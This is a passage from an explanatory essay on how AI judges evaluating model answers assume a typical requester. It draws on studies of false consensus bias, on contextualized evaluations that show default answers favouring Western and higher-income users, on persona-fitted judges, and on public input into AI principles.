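| Earth movement: can't decide | 20% | 37% | 6% | 79% |

Laypeople overestimated agreement by an average of 19 percentage points for pollution and 24 for earth movement. Judges overestimated their agreement with other judges by 26 points for pollution and 15 for earth movement, and their agreement with laypeople by 17 and 22. The judges who said no to earth movement were about right, but mainly because they were in the majority. On pollution, the four judges who said yes expected as much agreement as the 20 who said no, so a judge's estimate didn't indicate whether that judge was in the majority.

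Solan and colleagues chose disputes that people were likely to disagree about. Waldon, Brodsky and colleagues ran a larger test in *Predicting consensus in legal document interpretation* (2023), with 1,380 people and the 138 insurance claims later used to test AI models. People overestimated agreement by about 15 points on the claims that the researchers expected to be controversial, and slightly underestimated it in some cases where nearly everyone agreed.

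The researchers had also written claims that they thought the policy plainly did not cover, but only 72% of the answers were no. They acknowledged that they had shown some false consensus bias in writing the claims. A developer who writes a rubric is open to the same bias. If the developer thinks "shorter" obviously means three sentences, a colleague with the same habits may well agree, and neither will think of checking with users.

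Reminding judges that the reasonable person is someone else may not be enough. Solan and colleagues cite an experiment by Joachim Krueger and Russell Clement in which warning people about the bias did not significantly reduce it. A better method is to ask each person only what they would want, and count the answers. In the pollution story, the split was close, at 45% to 42%. If any one participant had been asked how many people agreed with them, their answer would have suggested a clear majority for their own side.

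These experiments tested people, and an AI judge might not make the same mistake for the same reason. But InstructGPT also overestimated agreement about the insurance claims, so an AI judge's estimate of how many senders want a light trim needs checking against a count of real senders who say they want one.

### Telling the evaluator who is asking

Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, studied what happens when evaluators learn more about the requester. They had GPT-4o classify 3,580 requests from five collections used to test language models. Only 2% were ambiguous, with several distinct meanings, but 76% were open-ended, with many possible good answers. "Make this email shorter" would be mostly open-ended. Three models then checked whether each request needed more context, and all three agreed that 1,881 did.

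For each of these requests, a model wrote about nine follow-up questions with possible answers. Someone who asks whether coffee is good for you, for example, might have high blood pressure. People who checked a sample found that 76% of the questions were important and 90% of the sets of answers were realistic. The researchers then picked one answer to each question, which gave every request an invented requester.

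They compared three pairs of models under three conditions. In the first, neither the models nor the evaluators saw the context. In the second, only the evaluators saw it. In the third, both saw it. Five AI judges evaluated every pair of answers, and three people evaluated each of 100 examples per pair of models in each condition. The table shows how often the majority preferred each model, with ties making up the rest.

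| Models compared | Evaluators | No context | Only evaluators see context | Both see context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | AI judges | 39–53 | 54–46 | 68–32 |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | People | 40–49 | 41–51 | 53–33 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | AI judges | 47–47 | 45–55 | 75–24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | People | 59–38 | 46–36 | 56–24 |
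| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | AI judges | 55–39 | 47–53 | 64–36 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | People | 39–54 | 37–50 | 49–34 |

Context also made AI judges agree with one another more. Without it, 64% to 73% of their verdicts matched the majority, depending on which models they were comparing. Context raised this by about 3 to 11 percentage points. Agreement among people rose by about 3 to 9 points, but only one of the six increases was statistically significant. With context, people and AI judges also gave somewhat fewer reasons based on surface qualities such as style.

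Greater agreement doesn't prove that the verdicts were better. The first two conditions used the same answers and differed only in the information the evaluators had. With that change, the AI judges reversed two rankings and broke a near tie, while people kept the same favorite in all three pairs. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that AI judges rely on explicit checks of whether an answer fits the context, which magnifies small differences. Five judges applying the same checks will tend to agree even if those checks give too much weight to minor points.

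The second condition would be unfair in training, like any hidden persona, but it is a good way to find out whom a model's ordinary answers suit, and Malaviya and colleagues used it for that. GPT-4o answered requests without any context, up to 1,000 for each of several characteristics, such as age or income. Gemini 1.5 Pro then rated how relevant each answer would be to different kinds of people, on a scale from 1 to 5.

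The ratings suggested that GPT-4o's default answers best suited people from Western cultures, those with middle to high incomes, and young and middle-aged adults. The answers also seemed to suit people with basic knowledge of the subject better than experts. Malaviya and colleagues describe this as a possible bias towards people who are "WEIRD", psychologists' abbreviation for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.

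They compared the model's ratings with people's on 25 requests for each of three characteristics. The correlation was 0.65 for age, 0.53 for culture and 0.28 for income. The findings on age and culture therefore have moderate support, but the finding on income depends mostly on one model's ratings. Gemini's ratings may also reflect assumptions about what people with low incomes find relevant, and this method can't separate those from a bias in GPT-4o's answers. Patel and colleagues found a small tilt in a similar direction, towards graduates, in models' judgments of reasonable amounts.

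Whether such a tilt is a fault depends partly on what the developer means by "reasonable". If most of a product's users are Western professionals, a default that suits them accurately reflects what is usual. It may still be unfair to everyone else, and it can reinforce itself if people the assistant serves badly stop using it and disappear from the data. A developer who justifies a default by its popularity should therefore also check how badly it serves people outside the majority.

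### Where the assumptions come from

An AI judge's idea of a typical requester comes from several sources. The text it first learned from includes only some people's emails and advice. Its later training reflects the preferences of raters, who for InstructGPT were English-speaking contractors living mainly in the United States and Southeast Asia. The developer also writes criteria, but these can leave the details to the judge, as OpenAI's phrase "an average, reasonable human being" does. The last source is the judge's prompt, which may or may not describe the requester.

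The prompt is the easiest of these to change, and the results with added context show that it can change a verdict, but it can't correct everything. When Malaviya and colleagues told GPT-4o about the requester before it answered, the model still served some kinds of people better than others. The gaps were especially large for the length and level of detail people wanted, which the email request leaves open. A judge might also struggle to tell how long an email a particular sender wants.

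Developers could adapt this method to find out what kind of requester a judge assumes by default. The judge would compare the same pairs of answers several times, first with no description of the requester and then with a different description each time. Suppose its verdicts without a description match those for an American manager in 90 pairs out of 100, but match those for a Kenyan student in only 60. The judge is then probably assuming a requester more like the manager. The result depends on how accurately the judge predicts what Kenyan students want, so developers would also need to ask some Kenyan students which answers they prefer.

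### Panels and judges fitted to individuals

Using several different judges seems a natural remedy. Solan and colleagues think courts should do something similar by treating disagreement among judges as evidence that a contract is ambiguous. The same rule would work for synthetic prompts, with disagreement among a varied panel of AI judges counting as evidence that a prompt is ambiguous.

Disagreement on a panel is a useful warning, but agreement shouldn't reassure a developer much. In the pollution story, five times as many court judges said no as said yes, while laypeople were almost evenly divided. A panel of court judges would have found the answer fairly clear and missed the public's disagreement. AI judges that learned from similar text may agree for equally unrepresentative reasons, as the study of advertising in chatbot answers suggested.

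A more ambitious remedy is to build judges that imitate particular people. In *PersonaJudge* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), 32 trained annotators compared pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset, choosing either answer or "neutral". Twenty-one judged 100 pairs each for helpfulness, and 21 judged 100 pairs each for harmlessness; ten people did both. They then watched replays of their sessions and explained their choices aloud.

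The researchers gave a model one to eight of a person's past judgments and had it predict that person's verdict on 60 new pairs. In the best case, its predictions were 9.9 percentage points more accurate than those of a model that knew nothing about the person. The spoken explanations helped most. Records of how people had used the interface often made the predictions worse, perhaps because He and colleagues put the records into a prompt as text, whereas Chang and colleagues trained a reward model on mouse movements.

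People whose judgments were further from the consensus tended to be harder to imitate. This is a serious limitation, since people with unusual views have the most to gain from a judge modeled on them. The annotators were also rating answers to other people's requests, so even a perfect imitation of an annotator would give the opinion of someone who hadn't made the request.

Synthetic prompts have no requester to imitate, but a developer could recruit a sample that resembles the product's users, fit a judge to each person, and let the judges vote. The votes would provide the shares that a distributional target needs. A simpler version is to ask the same people directly about a few hundred common requests and use their answers to correct an ordinary judge. This is probably the better place to start, because it relies on what people say they want rather than on a model's imitation of them.

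### Letting the public set the standard

Developers have also asked the public for general principles. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for an AI system. The resulting constitution shared roughly half of its ideas with Anthropic's own. A model trained on it showed less social bias on a standard test and was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's version. Public input can therefore change a model's principles without making it less useful. But all the participants were American, and general principles about fairness or honesty don't determine how short an email should be. The public would have to judge specific requests and answers to settle questions like that.

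There is a strong case for publishing the standard, whoever sets it. A judge given no description of the requester still relies on an implicit one, but nobody outside the company can see it or object to it. If a developer publishes that the typical sender is an office worker who will read the draft before sending it, users can point out that many people write to landlords, schools and relatives, and that some have an assistant that sends messages for them. The developer can then revise the description and check which verdicts change.

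People can dispute a company's description of the users its assistant serves only if the description is specific enough to be wrong, and the word "reasonable" alone is not. In the law symposium, Donald Braman argues that the reasonableness standard lets courts avoid open disputes over values by presenting them as questions of fact. A company that says only that its assistant serves reasonable users also avoids those disputes, since almost nobody will object to that.

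In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers should align an AI system with normative standards suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, rather than with the preferences of a user, a developer or humanity as a whole. The people the system affects, they say, should negotiate and agree on those standards. Applied to training, this would mean asking what a good assistant owes the requester, as well as guessing what the requester would like.

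For the email, such a standard might require the assistant to keep every date and promise, add nothing untrue and preserve the sender's meaning. It would also rule out the restaurant review with an invented visit, however popular. Stating these rules openly is more honest than letting a judge apply its own ideals under the word "reasonable", because anyone can see which rules describe what senders want and which limit what they can have. The standard also takes into account people who send no requests, such as the restaurant's owner and the email's recipient.

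The negotiation is the difficult part. A company can easily survey its users, but it is less clear who should speak for everyone who receives their emails, or what should happen when the two groups disagree. The assistant's role also leaves a lot undecided, since a good editor could shorten the same email to 160 words or to 50. The most workable arrangement is to use the agreed rules to exclude bad answers, and evidence from people who send such requests to choose among the rest. The developer would then publish the rules and the resulting defaults, for example as "keep all names, dates and requests; if the sender gives no length, write about three sentences and offer a lighter trim".
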